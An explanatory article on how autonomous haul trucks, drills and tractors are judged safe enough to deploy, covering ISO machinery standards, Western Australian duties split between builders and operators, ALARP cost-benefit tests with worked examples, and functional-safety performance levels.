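# How manufacturers decide when an autonomous machine is safe enough to ship

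## What is being decided, and who decides it?

In mining, farming and forestry, an autonomous machine is a mobile machine that does its normal work without a driver, though people may supervise it from a control room. Haul trucks have the longest commercial history, and Komatsu (2026) dates its first driverless system to 2008. Manufacturers now also sell driverless drills, dozers and tractors, and any of these machines can kill someone. Before a machine is put to work, its manufacturer and the company that will run it must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. They draw on engineering standards, tests, written safety arguments, legal approvals and the record of past accidents. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, face a broadly similar decision with much less experience to draw on.

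An encounter on a mine road shows what the decision involves. Komatsu's 930E-5AT haul truck carries 290 tonnes of rock. In the driverless version, software steers the truck along a mapped route and a control room follows it by radio. On ordinary shifts, the truck meets human-driven water carts, which are tankers that spray the road to keep the dust down. At one Western Australian mine, a driverless haul truck and a water cart collided.

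### The terms, applied to the truck

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Safety of machinery* (2010), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Engineers know the standard by its number, ISO 12100.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and harm means injury or damage to health. A hazard can be present throughout a shift, like the moving truck, or appear suddenly, as when a parked truck starts up while a fitter stands beside it. The ISO standard doesn't cover damage to property, animals or the environment, so a truck that flattens an empty water cart causes no harm in this sense, even though any mine would investigate the collision.

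*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A collision with the loaded truck at speed would probably kill the cart's driver, and engineers can do little to reduce that severity except slow the truck down. They can do much more to reduce the probability, by making the two vehicles come near each other less often and making the truck stop more reliably when they do.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after people have taken protective measures. ISO distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the smaller risk that remains after the user adds measures such as training, supervision and permits to work. The difference matters on the mine road because Komatsu can estimate how often its truck will fail to stop for an obstacle, but only the mine's operator knows how many carts it sends down that road in a day.

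Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* defines a *safety function* as a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Stopping for the cart is a safety function, but logging fuel use isn't, because the cart's driver is no worse off if the log fails. Engineers use a scale of performance levels to grade how reliably each safety function must work.

The *safe state* is the condition the truck should enter when something goes wrong, usually stopped with the brakes on. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's code of practice, defines it more broadly as any condition, running or shut down, in which a hazardous event is unlikely if autonomous activity continues. Leaving the safe state also needs care, and the department lists the risk of someone restarting the truck remotely without knowing what is around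 it.

An *acceptance criterion* is a condition, set before a test or review, that the machine must meet before release or use. For example, a mine might require the truck, fully loaded on its steepest wet descent, to stop short of a cart-sized target in every run. The criterion is set beforehand because a team that picks its threshold after seeing the results can always find one that the truck has passed. The department's own overall criterion is that a driverless operation should be at least as safe as one could reasonably expect the same operation to be with drivers, even when the truck loses contact with the control system. The department also expects mines to control hazards so far as is reasonably practicable, a test close to the one that safety engineers call ALARP.

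ISO 12100 calls the act of deciding "risk evaluation" and defines it as a "judgment, on the basis of risk analysis" of whether the risk reduction has met its objectives. A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), replaces "judgment" with "procedure". This probably changes less than it seems to, since somebody following the procedure still has to decide when further reduction is unnecessary.

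### Five decisions under one word

Shipping the haul truck involves a series of decisions, which different people make using different evidence. People in the industry still talk of "shipping" a machine as if it happened on one day.

The manufacturer signs off the truck's design. At this point there may be no specific mine to assess it for, so the conclusion that the truck is safe enough holds only for the roads, slopes, weather and tasks the manufacturer has assumed.

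The manufacturer then supplies the product to particular customers, and it can limit who receives it. John Deere sells its driverless tillage system to a limited group of North American farms and adds users season by season. In *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* (Reichenberger, 2025), Deere's chief technology officer, Jahmy Hindman, called this approach "crawl-walk-run" and said the company was "in the middle of walking".

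The next step is commissioning, in which the installer and the mine test the system where it will work, and the installer formally hands it over. These tests provide the first evidence about this truck on this road.

Starting driverless work is a separate decision, made mainly by the operating company. The department treats the choice to automate as commercial, but under the code a company had to show the regulator, in a project management plan, that it could manage the change. Bringing driverless trucks into an existing mine counted as a substantial change and required an addendum to the plan. The department advises mines to start small and simple and build capacity gradually.

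After that, for as long as the truck is in use, the department wants someone to approve each change to its design or configuration before it takes effect, then review the change, retest the system and keep a log. If a software update lengthens the truck's stopping distance by a few metres, for example, last year's braking tests no longer show how the truck brakes.

A poor decision late in the series can undo good ones made earlier. One risk on the department's list is a "virtual intersection" that nobody has created on the ground. The truck turns at a junction on the control system's map, but the cart's driver sees plain road and has no reason to expect a turn. This can happen even when every component works as its designer intended.

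### Who owes what to whom

The Western Australian code divides the work between "system builders", who design, make, import, supply or install the system, and "system operators", who use it. These are roughly the manufacturer and the operating company. Their main duties correspond as follows.

| Matter | System builder | System operator |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability of the site | Assesses the mine's proposal and joins the first site risk assessment | Writes the proposal and conducts the risk assessment |
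| Performance | Sets the standards and specifications, and gives assurance of testing | Keeps use within the specifications |
| Residual risk | Shares what it knows with the operator | Understands the risk and puts the information into the site's safety management plan |
| Site radio, servers and positioning | States what this equipment must achieve | Audits the equipment against those requirements |
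| People | Provides instructions for operation, maintenance and testing | Trains staff, writes work procedures and consults workers |
| Later changes | Supplies functional safety information for the whole life of the system | Runs change management, and seeks advice if specifications or components change |
| Incidents | Advises the operator | Records, reports and investigates |

The residual-risk row matters because the mine needs to know the truck's limits to plan for them. Suppose the manufacturer knows that thick dust shortens the distance at which the truck's sensors can detect a vehicle. If it tells the mine, the mine can water the road more often, lower the speed limit, or keep carts off the road while trucks are hauling. If it doesn't, the mine's safety plan will assume the truck can detect vehicles from farther away than it can in dust. The mine must also tell the manufacturer about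 traffic on the site, because the manufacturer cannot judge whether the site is suitable without that information.

The code only recommends this duty. It uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for recommendations, and both lists of duties use "should." The department does not specify how precise the residual-risk information has to be, so either a measured failure rate or a cautious paragraph in a manual could pass. The code still had some force, because a court could treat it as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and what was reasonably practicable. But it dates from 2015 and rests on a 1994 Act, and Western Australia introduced new mine safety laws in 2022. Its lists are therefore better evidence of how the industry divides the work than of what the law now requires. They are good evidence of that division because mine operators and equipment manufacturers sat on the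 working group that drew them up.

Real projects blur the two roles. The department accepts that the builder may be several companies, or the mine itself. US Sugar in Florida uses driverless Deere tractors running on a kit from another firm, Autonomous Solutions, with support from a local Deere distributor, according to Precision Farming Dealer. The Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia uses converted trucks, and The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) credits the results jointly to the equipment maker Epiroc and the mine's owner, Hancock Iron Ore. Under ISO's draft revision, the "designer" can be the manufacturer, an integrator, a supplier, or a user who makes a modification that affects safety. On that reading, a mine that alters how its trucks brake has a designer's duties as well as an operator's.

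The operating company affects how the machine performs, even without modifying it. Deere's tractors stop for possible obstacles, and debris blowing across the cameras can trigger a stop. No factory test would have settled how farmers should handle this. Hindman told Reichenberger that farmers with several seasons' experience now set their field boundaries so that the tractor works directly into the wind or directly with it.

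The department also left remote operations centres outside the code, which is a sizeable omission. Nordqvist (2026), in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*, notes that Rio Tinto monitors its Western Australian trucks from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from the mines.

### Design it out, guard against it, warn about the rest

ISO 12100 also sets the order in which designers apply protective measures. They first change the machine itself to eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk. They then add guards and protective devices for hazards they cannot reasonably eliminate and risks that design alone cannot reduce enough. Finally, they address the remaining risks with information for the user, such as signals, signs and the instruction handbook. The draft revision calls this the three-step method. Designers repeat it because a new measure can introduce a new hazard.

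For the truck, a lower top speed belongs to the first step. Sensors that detect the cart and apply the brakes are a safeguard. A lamp that shows the truck is in autonomous mode and the handbook's page on dust are both information. The mine can go further than any of these and take the person out of the cart. Komatsu offers driverless water trucks partly to reduce encounters with manned equipment.

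Measures that depend least on people's behaviour come first. A warning works only if the cart's driver notices it and acts on it, even at the end of a long shift. Each step down the list also moves work from the manufacturer to the operating company. A manufacturer that relies heavily on its handbook leaves its customer to train people to heed the warnings and to check that they do.

ISO 12100 is too general to tell anyone how far away a truck must detect a cart. It sits at the top of a hierarchy with three kinds of standard:

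- Type A standards give basic concepts and design principles for all machinery. ISO 12100 is one.
- Type B standards deal with one safety aspect (B1) or one kind of safeguard (B2) across many machines.
- Type C standards set detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines. Where a type C standard departs from a type A or B standard, the type C standard takes precedence.

A manufacturer can design to the requirements of a type C standard if a suitable one exists. Otherwise, it has to work out more of the requirements from its own risk assessment and then defend them. Driverless farm machinery largely lacks suitable type C standards. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), a type B1 standard in the series on autonomous farm machines, covers how to verify and validate them. According to the standard, farm machines and their functions vary too much for one accurate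 set of detailed requirements, so it gives general principles and leaves the detail to type C standards that others still have to write.

ISO 12100, the standard at the top of the hierarchy, is being revised, partly to fit the European Union's new Machinery Regulation. The October 2025 draft added material on AI, remote software updates and cybersecurity, but it failed its vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*. DIN, the German standards body, lists a further draft, *Safety of machinery* (2026), which was open for comment until 14 September 2026. Meanwhile, manufacturers work to the 2010 edition, which came out two years after the first commercial driverless haul trucks.

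### How many machines are at work

GlobalData, a research firm that tracks equipment mine by mine, publishes the broadest counts. Its *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) covers haul trucks, and its *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) covers the rigs that bore holes for explosives. Both include machines that have autonomous technology but may still run with an operator, so they overstate how many run without one.

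The other figures come from the companies themselves. International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025) gives Caterpillar's, and *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives those of CiDi, a Chinese autonomous mining technology company. Rollins, who listed several such figures together for the trade publication Skillings, warns that they are not directly comparable, because some count trucks in service and others count every truck shipped to date.

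| Machines | Number | Date | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haul trucks at surface mines, worldwide | 5,684, of which 3,843 in China | July 2026 | Analysts (GlobalData) |
| Blasthole drills at surface mines, worldwide | 426, of which 166 in Australia | June 2026 | Analysts (GlobalData) |
| Komatsu's largest class of truck, commissioned to date | 1,000 | April 2026 | Company (Komatsu) |
| Caterpillar trucks in operation | 690 | End of 2024 | Company (International Mining) |
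| CiDi trucks, shipped to date | More than 1,900 | June 2026 | Company (Gonzalez; Rollins) |
| Converted trucks at Roy Hill | 78 | November 2026 | Companies (The Construction Index) |
| Farms using Deere's driverless tillage | "would round up to 100" | November 2025 | Company (Reichenberger) |
| Driverless tractors at US Sugar | 5 | May 2026 | Company (Precision Farming Dealer) |

China accounts for most of the recent growth. Its fleet has grown almost sevenfold in two years. GlobalData's earlier counts, published by Mining Technology, were 562 trucks in 2024 and 2,090 in July 2025. Australia's fleet grew from 927 to 1,024 trucks between 2024 and 2025. So Western Australia's code developed around a kind of fleet that is now in the minority.

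In Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, GlobalData estimates that autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely operated machines make up only 4.2% of key mining equipment, up from under 1% in 2020. Ten mines hold 30% of these machines, and one Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, has 420 driverless trucks. Nordqvist reports that about 90% of the haul trucks at Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia are autonomous. He also cites CiDi's statement that one person can monitor around 100 trucks remotely. At that ratio, nobody in the control room can be counted on to notice one water cart in time, so the truck has to detect it and stop on its own.

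Farming is at a much earlier stage. A person still drives Deere's tractors from one field to the next, which is one reason the company began with the large fields of North America. Hindman expects general availability in "low single-digit years". Forestry has no comparable fleet figure, because GlobalData's counts cover mines and the farm announcements concern tractors on cropland.

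## How safe is safe enough?

Whoever approves the haul truck, at any of those five stages, needs a way to judge whether it is safe enough. British law requires a company to keep reducing risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Australian law has a similar rule, in which cost is the last consideration. Western Australia's code on autonomous mining adds a comparison with human drivers doing the same work. A manufacturer can also show that the machine meets a recognised standard. One truck can meet some of these criteria and fail others, and the criteria don't all bind the same company.

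### The scales and the ceiling

The British rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal had to decide which precautions were "reasonably practicable". It held that the mine's owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and that the risk is insignificant in comparison. Engineers call this standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". British statutes use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, treats the two as essentially the same in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025).

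The test is weighted towards safety, so a sensor that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents still has to go on the truck. The burden of proof is also on the company, which fails the test if it cannot justify leaving the sensor off. But the judges gave no number for "gross" disproportion, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says the courts have given it no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider.

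A rule about cost alone has no ceiling. If safety were expensive enough, a company could justify almost any risk to the people near its machines. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which dates from 2001, deals with this by putting limits around the cost test. They apply to one person's chance of being killed in a year:

- Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, HSE regards the risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except for fairly exceptional groups.
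- For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000.
- Below 1 in a million, for anyone, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and does not usually press for more, though the company must still take any reasonably practicable measure.

Between the upper and lower limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

HSE itself points out that the upper limits rarely affect decisions. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 14,564 in British mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, and 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and land-based fishing. Both rates are less than a tenth of the worker limit of 1 in 1,000, so a manufacturer who shows only that a driverless truck keeps workers below that limit has shown very little. The worker limit also came out of HSE's work on nuclear power stations.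 It covers the risk from a person's whole job, so a single machine shouldn't account for all of it.

The limits have no direct legal force over companies. HSE still relies on the framework, which it first published in 1988, but describes it as a guide to its own decisions and expressly not as guidance for the companies it regulates. Some industry bodies have adopted it anyway. In *Risk tolerability targets*, the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise this use, calling the targets "misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied". In June 2025 HSE said that it was reviewing its older advice to inspectors on ALARP but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

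### What is a second sensor worth?

An example with invented risk figures makes the cost test easier to judge. Forty people work around driverless trucks at a mine, and each has a 2 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by one. This risk is well below the worker limit, so the ALARP test applies. Fitting every truck with a second sensor would halve the risk.

Without the sensor, the expected number of deaths at the mine is 40 × 0.0002 = 0.008 a year. The sensor prevents half of these, which is 0.004 a year, or 0.04 over ten years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £80,000.

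The next step is to weight the comparison in favour of safety. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views that Britain's pipeline operators circulated, gives a formula for this. A company may leave out a measure if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor". With a factor of 10, the mine would have to fit the sensors unless they cost more than £800,000.

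The £2 million is close to the official figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is a valuation of the lost life, and the rest is financial, such as lost output. The valuation is based on small reductions in risk across many people, not on the worth of a particular person. HSE explained its 2001 figure of about £1 million by saying that an average individual would pay about £10 to cut a risk of death by 1 in 100,000. At that rate, 100,000 people would pay a total of £1 million for one fewer death.

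The factor of 10 is much harder to defend. HSE has no formula for it and judges each case separately, but its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's inspectors of other major hazards use similar rules of thumb. The people in the example are workers, so the factor should be about 3, which reduces the most the mine would have to spend to £271,680.

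| Assumptions | Deaths averted in ten years | Spending the test could require |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million per death, factor 10 | 0.04 | £800,000 |
| Official value, factor 10 | 0.04 | £905,600 |
| Official value, factor 3 | 0.04 | £271,680 |
| Official value, factor 1 (no tilt) | 0.04 | £90,560 |
| Factor 3, sensor cuts the risk by a quarter | 0.02 | £135,840 |
| Factor 3, starting risk of 1 in 14,564 | 0.014 | About £93,000 |
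| Factor 3, ten workers exposed | 0.01 | £67,920 |
| Factor 3, later benefits discounted at 1.5% a year | 0.04 | About £254,000 |

Every row from the fourth onwards uses the official value. The row with a risk of 1 in 14,564 uses the British mining death rate from 1999/2000, which covers every cause of death at work. The invented risk of 2 in 10,000 covers trucks alone, yet is nearly three times as high. Discounting takes a good deal of effort in formal appraisals but hardly matters over ten years.

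The row with ten workers shows a problem for driverless machines. Automation takes people out of the pit, and the fewer who remain, the less spending the calculation justifies to protect them, even though each of them is in as much danger as before.

On the cost side, HSE counts installation, operation, maintenance and any production lost as a direct result of the measure. If the second sensor stops trucks for blowing dust, the lost haulage is a cost. The company must subtract what it saves, such as repairs to trucks that no longer collide. It cannot count the price of a deluxe version when a standard one would do, and it cannot argue that it is short of money. If the sensors cost £400,000 over the ten years and saved £150,000 in repairs, the net cost would be £250,000 and the mine would have to fit them.

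HSE also estimates that a death at work costs the employer £111,200, about a twentieth of the total cost. A mine that counted only its own losses would therefore value the sensors' safety benefit at £4,448. In money terms, the ALARP test mainly makes a company count harm that it would not otherwise pay for.

### Leaving cost until last

Western Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2020 also requires companies to do what is reasonably practicable, and section 18 lists what they must weigh. They consider how likely the hazard is, how much harm it could do, what they know or ought to know about it, and which ways of removing or reducing it are available and suitable. They consider cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk, only after weighing these factors.

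The final test is thus very close to the one in *Edwards*, but a company has to start with the hazard. A mine must first ask whether the water cart needs to be on the haul road at all, rather than start with a budget for sensors and compare sensors. *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), a code under the new Act from the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, follows the same sequence: eliminate the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and otherwise minimise it with the most effective measures that are reasonably practicable. The order probably matters most early in a project, when moving a road is still cheap. Once the mine has built the road, the two legal tests should usually give the same answer.

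### As safe as with drivers

Under Western Australia's 2015 code, a driverless operation should be at least as safe as one with drivers. This criterion can be applied without putting a value on a life or choosing a disproportion factor, and it is easy to explain to people who work around the machines, such as water cart drivers.

Whether an autonomous machine is safe enough depends largely on which drivers it is compared with. The Department of Mines and Petroleum set the baseline at the level of safety that can reasonably be expected, so a mine with a poor record cannot use that record as its standard. Someone has to judge what is reasonable before anyone compares accident rates.

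The condition about lost communications makes the criterion considerably stricter. A driver whose radio fails can still see the road, but a driverless truck that loses its link may also lose its instructions, its knowledge of where other vehicles are, and the controller who could have stopped it. Without the condition, a company might average safety over the year, so that many safe hours with the radio working offset a few dangerous ones without it. The department ruled this out by requiring equivalent safety during the outages as well. In practice, the truck must be able to reach a safe state using only what it has on board.

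Parity with human drivers is a weak stopping point. Haul trucks with drivers kill people too, so matching them shows only that automation hasn't made safety worse. Suppose a driverless truck is as safe as a driven one, but a cheap sensor would make it twice as safe. Without the sensor, the truck matches the driven one but fails ALARP, because its risk is not as low as reasonably practicable. Parity works better as a minimum, alongside the duty to reduce risk further where reasonably practicable.

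### Meeting a standard

In the great majority of cases, according to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, regulators can decide whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) by looking at established good practice. These decisions need neither a cost-benefit calculation nor a comparison with human drivers. HSE counts published standards, including ISO's, among the possible sources of good practice, and expects companies to match it regardless of their own risk estimates. If good practice is to put a guard over a moving part, HSE expects the company to fit one, however briefly the machine will run. This assumes that the industry weighed cost against risk when it agreed on the practice, and that the result is still up to date.

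This spares a manufacturer from justifying every design detail from first principles, and it gives inspectors something definite to check. But the standard has to fit the machine. HSE warns that good practice may not exist for new hazards, or for unusual kinds of contact between people and a hazard. Driverless machines can present both. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for autonomous systems with machine-learning components, describe a trend away from detailed conformance to standards where the technology is new. Developers instead state the outcome the system must achieve and argue, with evidence, that it does so.

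Requiring the best available technology everywhere would not solve the problem either. In HSE's example, a furniture maker would have to keep the workshop as clean as a medicines factory.

### Which company does each criterion bind?

The duty to do what is reasonably practicable binds both companies and has more force than the other criteria. The 2026 Western Australian code lists designers, manufacturers, importers, suppliers and installers alongside mine operators, and states that several of them can hold the same duty at once. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 likewise puts duties on those who design and supply equipment for work as well as on employers.

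| Criterion | Manufacturer | Operating company |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP, or "so far as is reasonably practicable" | Legal duty, covering the machine's design and the information supplied with it | Legal duty, covering the site and the way people work there |
| HSE's yearly limits | No direct duty | No direct duty |
| As safe as with drivers | Supplies the performance figures for the comparison | Recommended in a code written under the previous Act |
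| A recognised standard | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |

The word "voluntary" is a little misleading. Under the 2026 code, a mine may use another method, such as an industry standard, if it gives equal or better protection. But a company that ignores the usual standard will have to show that its own method is as good. Both companies hold the legal duty, so neither can meet it by saying the other is responsible. For example, a mine that buys a truck built to every relevant standard still has to decide whether carts should share the road with it.

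### Can anyone trust the sums?

The company that would pay for the sensor also does the calculation. It chooses the figures for the starting risk, the sensor's effectiveness and the number of people exposed, and it knows which answer would be cheaper. Neither company has all the inputs.

Britain's railways give some idea of how this works when companies have guidance and tools for it. For its 2025 review, ORR talked to 22 train and freight operators, among others. It found good evidence that most companies tested whether measures were reasonably practicable, but they did so inconsistently. ORR monitors overall safety performance and acts when it finds a company breaking the law, but it does not routinely examine those decisions. This approach is sensible where accident data are plentiful, but with a new kind of machine, a regulator that waits for the data may not act until someone has died.

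Estimates made in good faith can also be badly wrong. The calculation multiplies its inputs together, so an error in one changes the answer by the same proportion. If the true yearly risk in the example were three times higher or three times lower, the £271,680 would become about £815,000 or £91,000. HSE's remedy is sensitivity analysis, which means changing each assumption to see whether the decision changes. It particularly wants this from a company that uses the calculation to argue against doing more. This works well because the company seldom needs an exact answer. Under every row of the table, the mine should buy the sensors if they cost £50,000 and would not have to if they cost £5 million. The decision is harder at £200,000, but the tilt towards safety in *Edwards*, together with the burden of proof on the company, should favour fitting them.

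A more serious worry is that companies will use the method to do less. HSE rules out the crudest version of this. Companies cannot use a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument in an ALARP decision, or to undermine existing standards and good practice. For example, a mine could not use one to justify leaving out a barrier that is normal at other mines.

In *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*, a follow-up letter to ORR's review, Godfrey and Hines (2026) describe how Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail network, began using a cost-benefit tool to assess recommendations from accident investigators. After two passenger trains collided at Salisbury, investigators asked it to reconsider upgrading older equipment that brakes trains at signals. Network Rail decided that the changes were not reasonably practicable and would not have dealt with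 the poor wheel grip identified in the investigation. It accepted recommendations on managing trackside vegetation after two other accidents because the safety benefit outweighed the cost. Using the tool therefore did not always lead to refusal, but three accidents are far too few to show whether it is biased towards either outcome.

HSE offers less protection with driverless machines than it appears to. A company cannot use a calculation to justify doing less than good practice requires, but this rule only helps where good practice exists. A manufacturer designing the first machine of its kind has little established practice to follow, so it relies most on the calculation when it has the least data.

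### Twenty deaths at once

The sum treats deaths as interchangeable. Suppose a driverless truck is expected to hit a crew bus and kill 20 people once in 2,000 years. That works out at 0.01 deaths a year, the same as one death every century, but few people would regard the two as equally bad.

HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the petrochemical sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where government ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations, so it does not settle the case of the bus. Below the limit, HSE allows the disproportion factor to rise with the severity of the possible accident but leaves the size of the increase to judgement.

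Western Australia relies more on process than on a number. Mine roads and other areas where mobile machines work count as a "principal mining hazard", meaning one with a reasonable potential to kill several people. The mine must have a specific plan for managing that hazard, even if such an accident is unlikely. The definition covers deaths in a single incident or across a series of recurring ones, which suits driverless fleets because a software fault, unlike a tired driver, can be present in every truck that runs the same version.

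### Better on average, worse for whom?

Averages can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. In another invented mine, trucks with drivers cause 0.010 deaths a year, 0.008 among the truck drivers and 0.002 among everyone else nearby. When the mine automates, deaths among truck drivers fall to zero because they are no longer in the cabs, but deaths among everyone else rise to 0.005 because the trucks are worse at noticing people. Total deaths halve, so the operation as a whole easily meets the criterion of being as safe as with drivers. But the other people nearby, including the water cart's driver, are in two and a half times as much danger as before.

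Requiring that nobody end up worse off would keep the drivers in their cabs, accepting 0.008 deaths a year to spare the others an extra 0.003. It is hard to call this the fairer outcome, especially if some of the same people do both jobs.

HSE's framework takes a middle course by letting risks move between people while setting yearly limits on the risk to any one person and keeping the duty to reduce risk further for those who remain exposed. HSE also acts when a group faces a higher risk than the average. In the late 1990s, the average British risk of dying in a gas incident was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough to be broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action because landlords who skipped safety checks were putting their tenants at greater risk. By the same reasoning, a mine should compare the trucks with drivers separately for each group of people nearby, and treat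 a worse result for any group as a reason to look for further measures.

The mine pays the cart's driver, and Western Australian law requires it to consult workers whom a safety matter directly affects. Someone walking on a public path beside a field with a driverless tractor gets no wage and has no such right to be consulted. If that walker's risk were 2 in 10,000 a year, as in the sensor example, it would be twice HSE's limit for the public, and no cost calculation could justify it.

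Below the limit, the calculation applies again, and it justifies very little spending to protect a lone walker. Halving an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 for one person over ten years averts 0.0005 deaths. Even with the factor of 10 that HSE's inspectors reserve for high risks to the public, the farm would not have to spend more than £11,320, which might be enough for a fence. A manufacturer that did the same calculation for 1,000 farms, each with one such walker, would arrive at £11.3 million, which could pay for a lot of work on how the tractor detects people.

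## How does a hazard become a design requirement?

A brake engineer needs testable requirements, such as a stopping distance and a limit on how often the brakes may fail, because the engineer cannot test whether a truck's risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Functional safety, the discipline of making safety functions work reliably or fail harmlessly, provides a way to derive such requirements. A team starts with a hazard such as "the truck does not stop for a person", scores it, and converts the score into a performance level, from a to e, that the design must reach.

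Which standard applies depends on the machine. ISO 13849 covers machinery in general, ISO 25119 covers tractors and other farm and forestry machines, and ISO 19014 covers earth-moving machines, including haul trucks. ISO 13849 gives the general method, but it does not specify which safety functions a particular machine needs or what level each must reach (ISO, 2023).

### Scoring the failure

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 19014-1, sets out the procedure that would apply to the haul truck. The team lists every control function and every way it could fail. For example, brakes can fail to apply, fail to release, or apply without a command. If a failure could injure someone, the team scores its severity, exposure and controllability. The team ignores any redundancy inside the system when scoring, so adding redundancy does not lower the target the system must meet.

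The team rates severity from S0, harm that needs no more than first aid, to S3, a death. It uses the worst harm that could realistically happen, so a loaded haul truck hitting a person is rated S3.

Exposure is the share of the time in which a failure could hurt somebody. The team multiplies three percentages:

E = A × H × P

A is the share of the machine's time spent on a task, such as travelling. H is the share of that task during which the failure would be dangerous. P is the share of the dangerous time during which somebody is in the danger zone. A result below 1% is E0, from 1% up to 10% is E1, and 10% or more is E2.

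Controllability depends on whether the operator could still prevent the harm. The team considers whether the operator would notice the failure, have time to react, and have another control to use. Scores run from C0, for high controllability, to C3, for none.

Tables from the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024), which reproduce ISO's 2021 edition, show the result for a truck with a driver. Brakes that fail to apply score S3. The truck travels up to 90% of the time, and for 28% of that time it is on a downhill bend or trying to stop, when the failure is dangerous. The driver is always in the cab, so P is 100%, and exposure comes to about 25%, or E2. The driver can still reach for the parking brake, which gives C2. The brakes therefore need level d.

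With a driverless truck, the person at risk is someone on the road. The same tables assume that light vehicles and pedestrians are in the danger zone on a mine haul road for at most 5% of the time. If the truck could hit them whenever it was travelling, exposure would be 90% × 100% × 5% = 4.5%, or E1. But nobody is in the cab to pull the parking brake, and a controller watching dozens of trucks is unlikely to react in time, so controllability should be C3. The tables give level d to another failure with the same scores, in which the truck steers into a light vehicle or pedestrian without being commanded to. Removing the driver reduces exposure but makes the failure harder to control, so the required level stays the same.

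The water cart is closer to the boundary between exposure levels E1 and E2. ISO assumes that other machines are in the danger zone on a haul road up to 10% of the time, which makes exposure 9%, or E1. If the figure were 12% on a busier road, exposure would be 10.8%, or E2. In the published tables, each step up in exposure raises the required level by one, so the truck would probably need level e. The mine's traffic can therefore change how reliable the truck has to be, but ISO leaves the assessment of a particular site to the machine's owner.

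Most manufacturers of conventional machines can look up the required levels. The June 2026 final draft of part 5 of ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* lists them for machines from dump trucks to trenchers, and ISO published the finished edition on 9 October 2026. But the tables are based on a normal layout of driver's controls, and moving the brake from a pedal to a lever is enough to change a score. The manufacturer of a driverless truck therefore presumably has to repeat the analysis, reusing whatever data still apply.

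The other standards score similar factors on different scales. *Functional Safety and Risk Assessment*, a chart from the safety controls maker Pilz, gives the severity and exposure scales for ISO 13849.

| | ISO 13849 | ISO 25119 | ISO 19014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1 (slight) or S2 (serious, including death) | S0 to S3 | S0 to S3 |
| Exposure | F1 (seldom or short) or F2 (frequent or long) | E0 to E4 | E0 to E2 |
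| Chance of avoiding harm | P1 (possible) or P2 (scarcely possible) | C0 to C3 | C0 to C3 |
| Result | a to e | Ordinary quality control, or a to e | Ordinary quality control, or a to e |

The truck scores S2 and P2 on ISO 13849's scale. That gives level d if people are seldom in its way and level e if they often are, which agrees with the result from ISO 19014.

### What the letters mean

ISO 13849 assigns each letter a range of hourly rates of dangerous failure, as the control-equipment maker IDEC explains. The last column converts these rates into the average time between dangerous failures for one machine running day and night.

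| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | From 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | From 3 in a million up to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | From 1 in a million up to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | From 1 in 10 million up to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | From 1 in 100 million up to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

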